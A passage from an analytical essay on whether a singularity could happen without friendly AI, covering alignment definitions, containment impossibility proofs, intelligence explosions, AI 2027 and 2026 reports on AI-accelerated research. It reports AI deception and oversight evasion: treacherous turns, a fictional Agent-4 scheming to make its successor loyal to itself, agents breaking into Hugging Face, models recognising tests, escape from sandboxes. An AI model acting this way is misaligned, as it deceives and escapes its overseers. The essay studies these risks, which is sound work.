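where V(a) is the value of the action if life does have meaning. The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect any choice, and people should always act as though life has meaning. Since humans have failed for millennia to discover what that meaning is, they should build something intelligent enough to find out. Anyone who objects that it might wipe out humanity is saying either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

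Yudkowsky later identified the argument's central mistake as the unstated assumption that by "right" people mean whatever would compel any mind to act. The argument does not show that any consideration compels every possible mind, or that such a consideration, if one existed, would have anything to do with human ideas of right and wrong.

The change began with a much smaller doubt. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a companion essay, dates it to 2000, when it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute. To be fair to such people, the AI would need a fallback morality in case pure logic supplied no motives. Yudkowsky tried to work out how to write a morality into a machine, and in doing so he gave up his old belief. By 2016 the rejection of automatic benevolence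 was the first thesis on a list that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but the jargon in the rest of the thesis left him unsure whether to accept it.

Yudkowsky's change of mind proves nothing by itself, but his earlier view shows why moral convergence might not make a singularity friendly. In a mailing-list exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that programmers should make an AI seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of values. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence would make a machine moral, since very intelligent people can be very wicked, and added that in any case people would want to make sure it was kind to them. Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would be immoral. A superintelligence that followed the true morality, whatever that turned out to be, might have good reason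 to be unkind to humans.

Chalmers allows for something similar when he says that replacing humans with other minds would plausibly be bad for humans, though there is a case that it would be objectively good. So the Kantian argument that superintelligence would be friendly needs an extra premise, that what is right is also good for people. If that premise is false and every superintelligence converges on what is right, then a singularity could happen even though friendly AI would be impossible even in principle. This position is consistent, but it requires a very demanding theory of morality, and in 1998 Yudkowsky only hoped that superintelligences would converge on what is right.

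### Is there such a thing as a friendly goal?

The second premise is that at least one goal is friendly, but people disagree about what is good for them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes researcher Gordon Worley's attempt to define alignment exactly. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with humanity over a set of choices if, whenever humanity ranks one choice at least as high as another, the AI does too. Worley adds that humanity may not have consistent preferences, which would be a problem for the definition.

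In a classic voting paradox, three people are choosing among policies A, B and C. Ana ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the majority view counts as the group's ranking, an AI with a consistent ranking can satisfy Worley's definition only by treating all three policies as equally good, so it can't help the group choose.

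Another defect of the definition is that an AI indifferent to everything satisfies it. An AI that ranks all outcomes equally always ranks y at least as high as x, so it would count as aligned even though it ranks human extinction as high as human flourishing.

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the same kind of difficulty arises in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known theorems show that no ranking of such outcomes can satisfy all of a short list of conditions, each of which most people find compelling. Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single exact objective. He suggested uncertain objectives instead, which could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

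These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to find the best possible future for everybody. They are much less of a problem for the second premise, because a friendly AI only has to be reliably good for humanity. Add extinction to the choices facing Ana, Ben and Cleo, and all three will put it last. An AI could prevent that outcome and leave the group to argue about A, B and C. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes that people could design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, and a machine like that wouldn't need a complete ranking of possible worlds. (Schwitzgebel also suggests that superintelligent AIs might themselves be humanity's worthy descendants, which stretches the idea of being good for people a good deal further.)

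Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) raises a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed about everything. It starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people are lucky, machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that a kind owner's pets are still pets. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A benevolent dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, because people would have no way to resist if the dictator stopped being benevolent.

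Sparrow thinks that even an AI certain never to want to harm anyone would not avoid this charge, since it could still harm people if it wanted to. Freedom would be safe only if the design made it impossible for the AI ever to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and thinks that a permanently fixed idea of human interests would itself be dangerous, because it might come to differ from what people actually want. Limiting the machine's power from outside is no easier. Chalmers considers running a superintelligence inside a sealed virtual world, and concludes that if it wanted to get out, it almost certainly would.

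How much this damages the second premise depends on how much freedom matters. If freedom is one good among several, a superintelligence that ended disease and poverty could be good for humanity on balance even if it took away some of people's freedom. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should accept that trade. But if nothing that dominates people can be good for them, and a superintelligence inevitably has the power to do so, a friendly AI would have to make itself less powerful, presumably by becoming less intelligent. That goal falls under Armstrong's exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Friendly superintelligence would then be impossible in principle, even if orthogonality held for all the goals Armstrong meant it to cover.

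In that case the logical argument would fail at its second premise, and a singularity could happen without friendly AI being possible. Sparrow, for example, takes an intelligence explosion to be a real prospect, denies that a friendly superintelligence would leave people free, and concludes that researchers should reconsider building AI at all. But the strict reading seems too demanding as a test of friendliness, because even a machine that nobody had any complaint about would fail it.

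### What the impossibility proofs prove

Other writers argue that nobody can make a superintelligence safe, and some of them offer proofs. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can't remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. People may get safer AI but never completely safe AI, and he thinks only complete safety is adequate when human existence is at stake. Following Yudkowsky, his paper distinguishes between a mathematical proof that something is impossible and nobody being able to see a way to do it, and Yampolskiy aims for the proof.

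*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the most widely reported proof. It builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. Then a programmer could write a second program that uses H to check its own code, loops for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong about this program, so it can't be right in every case.

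Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Harm humans.

The new program reaches its second step only if T stops. So a method that could always tell whether a program will harm humans could also tell whether T stops, for every T and every I. Turing showed that no method can always tell whether a program stops, so no method can identify every harmful program. The authors conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible, because it would require such a method.

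Suppose a program sets a counter to ten, subtracts one repeatedly until the counter reaches zero, then prints "done" and stops. We can prove that it halts, because the counter reaches zero after ten subtractions, and we can see that it harms nobody. Both facts are consistent with the halting theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the same point with a program that only prints "I am not dangerous". It also draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

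The theorem shows that every checking method fails on some program, which doesn't imply that every program is harmful. It actually requires some programs to be safe, because if every program harmed people, a checker that always answered "harmful" would never be wrong. Likewise, a proof that no method can sort superintelligent programs into harmful and harmless ones would imply that some of them are harmless. Such a proof could therefore never show that all superintelligences are dangerous, though a harmless one isn't necessarily beneficial.

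Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable, but argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so checking it would mean checking them all. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that solving real problems doesn't require it to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, yet people choose which ones to follow for reasons. This seems right, because being able to run a harmful program is very different from being disposed to run it. The original paper also claims less than its publicity does. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, checks on whether a machine is harmful will have a small but never zero error rate. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* accurately reports that "no single algorithm" can solve the problem,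 but its headline makes a much stronger claim.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and argue that, because no one can check an arbitrary AI after the fact, designers should build AIs from parts and operations already proved safe. One of their designs takes any model that is certain to halt and adds a judge, a program that tests each output before release. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases a default answer known to be acceptable. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge by construction.

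Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the judge. Writing a judge that captures human values is the hard part. The guarantee can also fail if a designer runs the model in a loop, as today's AI agents do, because the judge has tested only single outputs and the whole system may never halt. Melo and colleagues therefore want a built-in limit that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Whether a machine with such a limit could be a superintelligence is an open question.

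Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this doesn't go far enough. He grants that a fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at one moment, though the check may take impossibly long. But he treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program's next version will be safe. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, since a supervisor capable of the job would need a supervisor too. He concludes that lasting guarantees of safety are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general.

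The theorem is about all self-modifying programs, so the counter example has a counterpart here. Imagine a program that prints the number 1, rewrites itself to print 2, and stops. The next version prints 2 and rewrites itself to print 3, and so on. Every version behaves differently from the last, yet a short proof shows that all of them print one number and stop. Gumbau Mezquita would presumably answer that this program isn't general, and it certainly isn't. But then the conclusion rests on a definition, because the paper requires a general system to be capable of open-ended self-modification. An AI that adopted only those changes that it could prove safe might still become far more capable than people. (A further obstacle, Löb's theorem, arises when a system has to trust a successor's proofs.)

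Even if these arguments succeeded completely, they would rule out only guarantees. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, but most bridges are reliable. A superintelligence could likewise be reliably good for humanity even if nobody could certify it. It could also be good for humanity without being under the human control that Yampolskiy's definition requires. The lack of a guarantee matters more for whether people could build a friendly AI on purpose, and whether they should take the risk, than for whether one is possible.

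The argument that nobody can make a superintelligence safe gives no reason to think that people couldn't build one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine exists, and Yampolskiy concentrates on recursively self-improving superintelligence because he expects technology to force people to face that case eventually. If they are right about safety, a singularity could still happen, but it would be unfriendly.

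## A singularity driven by unfriendly AI

The proofs that nobody can make a superintelligence safe start from the assumption that one will arrive. For that to happen, developers would only have to keep making AI more capable without solving alignment. Once an AI was better than they were at AI research, it could take over the research, and it might have its own reasons to continue. The process would end in a superintelligence that didn't share human aims. No step requires that friendly AI be possible.

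### How the explosion could run

Ordinary motives are enough to start a singularity driven by unfriendly AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, observe that economic incentives favour fast development over safe development, and that governments may race to be first with powerful AI. Curiosity also favours speed over safety. They quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about the consequences only after it works.

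A careful team can't solve this problem alone. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect that if one team builds a dangerous AI and keeps it locked in a sealed computer, other teams will be close behind, and some may be less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces an index from the same year that graded seven AI companies on their preparations for existential threats. No company got more than a D, although the companies expected to reach human-level AI within the decade. The Future of Life Institute, which compiled the index, campaigns for more caution, so a company might dispute its grade.

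The next step is for AI to take over AI research. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe one way this could happen suddenly. Computers could keep getting cheaper while nobody knows how to write the software for general intelligence. When somebody finally writes it, there would already be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies, a situation they call a "computing overhang". The copies might soon outnumber people and think thousands of times faster than they do. Today's companies have not left their hardware idle, but the computers that train a large model can afterwards run many copies of it, so a milder overhang is still likely.

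The AI's own motives could then keep the intelligence explosion going. Muehlhauser and Bostrom predict that, because of instrumental convergence, advanced AIs with almost any final goal will have a reason to improve themselves. For example, an AI might make 100 paperclips a day and have 1,000 days to make as many as possible. If it starts at once, it will make 100,000. If it first spends 100 days redesigning itself to work twice as fast, it will make 180,000 in the remaining 900 days. If every further doubling also takes 100 days, it can make the most paperclips, 5.12 million, by spending the first 800 days on eight redesigns and the last 200 on production.

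The example also shows the limits of the tendency. With T days left, stopping for c days to become m times faster is worthwhile only if

m(T − c) > T

so a redesign that takes 100 days and doubles the AI's speed is worthwhile only if more than 200 days remain. An AI with a task that it can finish this afternoon has no reason to redesign itself. The sum also assumes that the redesigned AI will still want paperclips, which a cautious AI might doubt.

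An intelligence explosion could progress far without instrumental convergence, because developers already want more capable AI. An AI with no ambitions of its own would advance it just as well by improving other AIs when asked. The AI's own motives become essential only if people stop asking for improvements or lose the power to decide.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect the outcome to be bad for people even if the AI is not hostile to them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The AI would also realise that people might get in its way because they want to keep their resources.

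### Who expects this

Muehlhauser and Bostrom think that giving an AI humane values is difficult but may be possible. They therefore think research could prevent an unfriendly singularity, and they recommend doing that research early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that people could solve alignment in principle, but that at the present rate somebody will build a superintelligence first. Developers train modern AIs instead of writing their goals line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to have goals that nobody chose. Conitzer picks out a detail of the book's takeover story, in which the AI gradually comes to think in concepts as different from ours as the language of science is from folk theory, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts no longer detect them.

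Yudkowsky had offered a test of such views in the 2016 exchange with Caplan. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI could pass as human in an hour's conversation that tested every ability an hour allows. This bold prediction is hard to score because he added that an AI would need to be strictly superhuman to pass.

In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that this century's technology would make possible "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions times the mental capacity of a human. He calculated that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵² bits a second, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. These figures measure switching operations, not intelligence, and de Garis accepted that neuroscience would still be needed to make the hardware intelligent.

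By 2012 de Garis had fallen out with the transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reports that he called them delusional. He called the idea that an artilect could remain friendly through every change it made to itself "naïve and intellectually contemptible". He thought that people could not anticipate the motives of something so superior to them. He also feared that cosmic rays would alter an artilect's tiny circuits and change its goals.

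The point about cosmic rays is weak, because random damage seems at least as likely to make a machine stupid as to make it hostile, and a capable machine would have good reason to correct such errors. De Garis's better argument was that artilects would be so complex that developers could only find out what they would do by running them. Running a machine is a reasonable way to test whether it is intelligent, but if a superhuman machine is unfriendly, developers may find out too late. Trial and error could therefore lead them to superintelligence without ever giving them a safe way to test for friendliness.

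De Garis expected artilects to arrive, politicians to try to ban them, and a war between their supporters and opponents to kill billions. 33rd Square considered the ban his weakest argument, because someone with the ability and the will would build artilects anyway.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom think friendly AI may be buildable, Yudkowsky and Soares think it can't be built in time, and de Garis thought nobody could build it at all. They still describe much the same intelligence explosion, because it doesn't depend on whether friendly AI is possible.

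### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such an explosion month by month in a fictional scenario. An American company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research, partly to stay ahead of China. Each model helps build the next. By autumn 2027, a model named Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies at about 50 times human speed.

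In the story, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 to succeed at its tasks and to appear honest, and Agent-4 ends up with unintended goals. It does its assigned research because this also helps it get what it wants, but it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Researchers find evidence that something is wrong, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the company stops relying on Agent-4, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and manages to align their successors.

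The scenario is an illustration, not evidence. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, though a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. The scenario does show that the steps are consistent with one another. In both endings, the intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, whether or not OpenBrain solves alignment. Solving alignment determines what happens to people.

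### Would an unaligned AI be any use?

A practical objection to this is that a research assistant that ignores instructions, fakes results or works on its own project is useless. A company that couldn't align its AIs would therefore have no automated researchers, and without them it couldn't set off an intelligence explosion. On this view, capability can't get far ahead of alignment, because alignment is part of what makes an AI useful.

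In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore makes a related argument about machines that people program to be friendly but that do something terrible, like the nanny of the title. Loosemore finds such scenarios logically incoherent and thinks the system would probably detect the problem itself immediately. An AI clever enough to outwit everybody should be able to notice that people didn't want a dopamine drip. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, noticing what people meant wouldn't make the AI care about it.

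The objection is right that useful work requires some alignment. If AIs never did what anyone asked, developers could not use them to build better ones. But the alignment required is fairly modest. A bookkeeper who intends to rob the firm may keep perfect accounts for years to gain access to the money. Grey and Segerie use the established term "treacherous turn" for the equivalent in AI, where a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough.

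An AI can also be useful and unsafe without having a secret plan. Engineers can benefit from an AI that often makes mistakes if they can check its work and discard the failures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That success rate makes Claude a very useful programmer, but a superintelligence that treated humanity well 76 per cent of the time would be a catastrophe, and people might be unable to check its work.

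Events in 2026 also count against the objection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Anthropic had incidents of its own. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress blaming these on a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter. Whichever explanation is correct, the agents broke into other people's systems and were still useful enough that their developers kept using agents in research.

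### How much AI research AI now does

Jack Clark of Anthropic expects that AI systems may soon be able to design and train more capable successors by themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

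Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The best model's average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

It is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic picked 129 moments because the researcher had chosen badly, and asked models to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

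People outside the companies can try a small version of this. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so from a single prompt, then made some improvements when asked. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that made it, as expected with so little computing power. Conitzer was mainly surprised by how smoothly it went, but carrying out the standard steps doesn't show that an AI can find a way to improve on the best existing models.

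The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration.

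The exact number is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

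The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but the two figures could also both be roughly right. If a little over half of the work went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster, all of it together would take half as long. Anthropic's engineers already face a bottleneck of this kind, as they now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

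If AI doubled the speed of research once and then gave no further boost, progress would be faster but wouldn't feed on itself, so there would be no intelligence explosion. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Zvi calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that AI will learn to do the part of the work that people still do, whereas the acceleration so far comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant.

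That part is mainly judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether present training methods can produce such judgement, but doubts that progress requires it. Most advances in AI come from small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. AI may also acquire judgement later, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Small steps can speed up research while people still choose its direction, but a system that designed its successor alone would have to make those choices itself. If its judgement was poor, it might trust the wrong results and make the wrong changes.

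### Whether alignment is keeping up

An unfriendly explosion requires AI's capability to grow faster than people's ability to align it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. One limitation it listed was that models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

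The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Although it doesn't show that the models were secretly hostile, it suggests that they were safe largely because they were weak, and a model that contributes to research on its successors helps remove that protection.

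A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found an earlier version of Anthropic's case inadequate, partly because that version overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. An intelligence explosion might therefore be well under way before AI had replaced the researchers.

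If AI can speed up capability research, it might also speed up alignment research enough to keep pace. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for supervising superhuman systems. The experiment measured how much of the gap the supervised model closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

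The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is evidence that AI can help with alignment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Much capability research already has a score, such as how fast a program runs or how many answers a model gets right. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence will be good for people, so AI that is best at raising scores will probably help capability research more than alignment research.

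Conitzer has a deeper doubt about automated alignment research, which he discusses with reference to Bowkis and colleagues (2026). He welcomes help from AI but calls full automation close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand all alignment research over to an AI, building that AI is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without the AI's help. Conitzer still thinks some automated process would be better than none if companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

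## A singularity from minds nobody designed

A singularity driven by unfriendly AI still needs somebody to make a superhuman AI, and a sceptic can deny that anyone ever will. If nobody can make a superhuman AI, nobody can make a friendly one, and a singularity may also seem impossible.

Superhuman AI might be "unbuildable" in either of two senses. It might be too complicated for people to design, and yet they might get it by training, by copying a brain or by accident. Bakers, for example, had no idea how to design a yeast cell, but they kept yeast alive and used it to make bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. The other sense, which rules out superhuman AI altogether, is that nobody can get it by any method, just as nobody can get a perpetual-motion machine.

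### Minds from training and evolution

Chalmers doubts that anyone will reach human-level AI by writing the whole program directly, but he leaves open both machine learning and artificial evolution. In machine learning, people write a learning algorithm and run it in a suitable environment, and the system develops its abilities as it runs. In artificial evolution, they test a population of programs, keep the best, make slightly altered copies and test again. After enough rounds, the surviving programs may be very good at the task, even though nobody knows how they do it. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so people already make capable machines without designing them in detail.

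Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion could begin well below the human level, with any system that can repeatedly build a better version of itself. People would then have designed only the first system. He isn't sure that such systems exist, and the best-known theoretical example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", faces large practical obstacles. Vinge thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

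People who can't design a mind can't design its values either, because the values are part of how the mind works. Training selects for behaviour, and different values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for true answers and checks them against an encyclopedia. An AI that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to agree with the encyclopedia will get identical scores until the encyclopedia is wrong. Until then, only a developer who understood the AI's workings could tell which of the two it was. Chalmers worries most about evolution, since systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species.

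Developers can still make an AI that nobody designed more likely to be friendly by selecting or rewarding the actions they want, even if they don't know how likely friendliness is. Breeders similarly made dogs friendly by breeding from the friendlier ones, without designing their brains. But breeders had many generations to work with and could continue after a dog bit someone, whereas a superintelligence that turned out badly might leave nobody able to try again.

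Friendly AI is still possible on this route, since a trained superintelligence might happen to be friendly, but people would have no reliable way to make a friendly one on purpose. That wouldn't prevent a singularity, because trial and error could still produce a superintelligence.

### Networks that wake up

Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
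- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The network route needs the least planning. Vinge thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring on a singularity before anything else did. One reason was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that without the help administrators got from its "group mind", the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity.

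This is good evidence that a network makes its users more effective, but poor evidence that a network can become a mind, because connecting things isn't enough to make them intelligent. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring by favouring animals whose wiring worked, whereas engineers build the internet to deliver messages, and nothing selects it for thinking as a whole. The internet has grown enormously since 1993 without any sign of becoming a mind. A team of researchers is a more plausible candidate, and Vinge also suggested using local networks to turn teams into a sort of combined organism. But a team still depends on its members, who can't think or talk much faster than other people.

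If a network did become intelligent, nobody would have chosen its values. They might not resemble its members' values, just as drivers who all want to get home quickly can produce a traffic jam none of them wanted.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean recording a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. It is the basis of Chalmers's main argument that AI is achievable, which in full runs:

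1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Biology supports the first premise, since every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that no ordinary computation can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on special quantum processes. Chalmers replies that engineers could perhaps build machines that use those processes too. A more serious objection is that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, affects the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical. He sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way people couldn't emulate, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

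Brain emulation could work even if nobody understood intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without knowing how the program works. Similarly, someone with good models of individual brain cells and their connections could reproduce a whole brain without knowing how it thinks.

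The second premise is the hard one in practice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, divides the work into scanning a particular brain and finding the rules by which its neurons respond and change. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections, and existing scanning methods destroy the brain. Scanning one with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. A method that swells the tissue until the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes might take 16,000. Neuroscientists know fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds, but much less about how connections change over hours and days. An emulation without those slower changes couldn't learn or form memories.

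Emulating even a fruit fly's brain is still out of reach. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, a company called Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concludes from this year's virtual flies that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon's published brain model is based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each link by counting connections and multiplying by a single constant. That was enough to produce some simple behaviours, but a wiring diagram omits the links' true strengths and delays.

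Max Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that the first human brain emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. If training can produce superhuman AI, emulation is therefore unlikely to come first, so emulation matters more if training fails.

In such a world, emulations would at first be only as intelligent as the people they came from. Chalmers suggests that many of them, running on fast hardware, might find a way to go further. Whether they could depends on why people couldn't design a superhuman mind. A thousand fast emulations could make up for a lack of time, but not for a human inability to understand the problem, which they would share. Vinge calls a faster human mind "weakly" superhuman and doubts that speed alone can produce the "strong" kind, since a dog's mind running for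 a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. But emulations could also alter copies of themselves at random and keep whatever worked, which would be artificial evolution again, starting from a person.

### An emulated person as a friendly AI

An emulated person might count as a friendly AI, which is a problem for using emulation to show how a singularity could happen without one. Suppose someone emulates a kind and sensible doctor and runs the program at 100 times human speed, so that it can do nearly two years of work in a week. The program is an artificial intelligence, it is superhuman at least in Vinge's weak sense, and it cares about people. It seems to be a friendly AI, even though nobody had to define what is good for humanity or write any values into a machine.

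Chalmers expects emulations to have the same basic values as the people they come from, and faults that people at least understand. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes a true emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", although it opposes the research because partial successes would help others build dangerous AI. If this is right, a singularity that began with emulations would usually happen in a world where friendly AI was possible, so it would be a poor example of one happening without that possibility.

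However, the copy has to be good. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes behind them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that projects may use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The result could behave just like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else. Small errors could matter too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the effects of slightly wrong learning rules to those of long-term drug use, which can leave a person recognisable but with different emotions and a different personality.

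Even a perfect copy of a person might not be friendly. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, observes that emulations wouldn't be aligned with people, because people aren't aligned with one another. The doctor may be decent partly because colleagues, patients and courts can object, and an emulation might have little to fear from them. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* argues that large differences in power have tended to lead to abuse throughout history.

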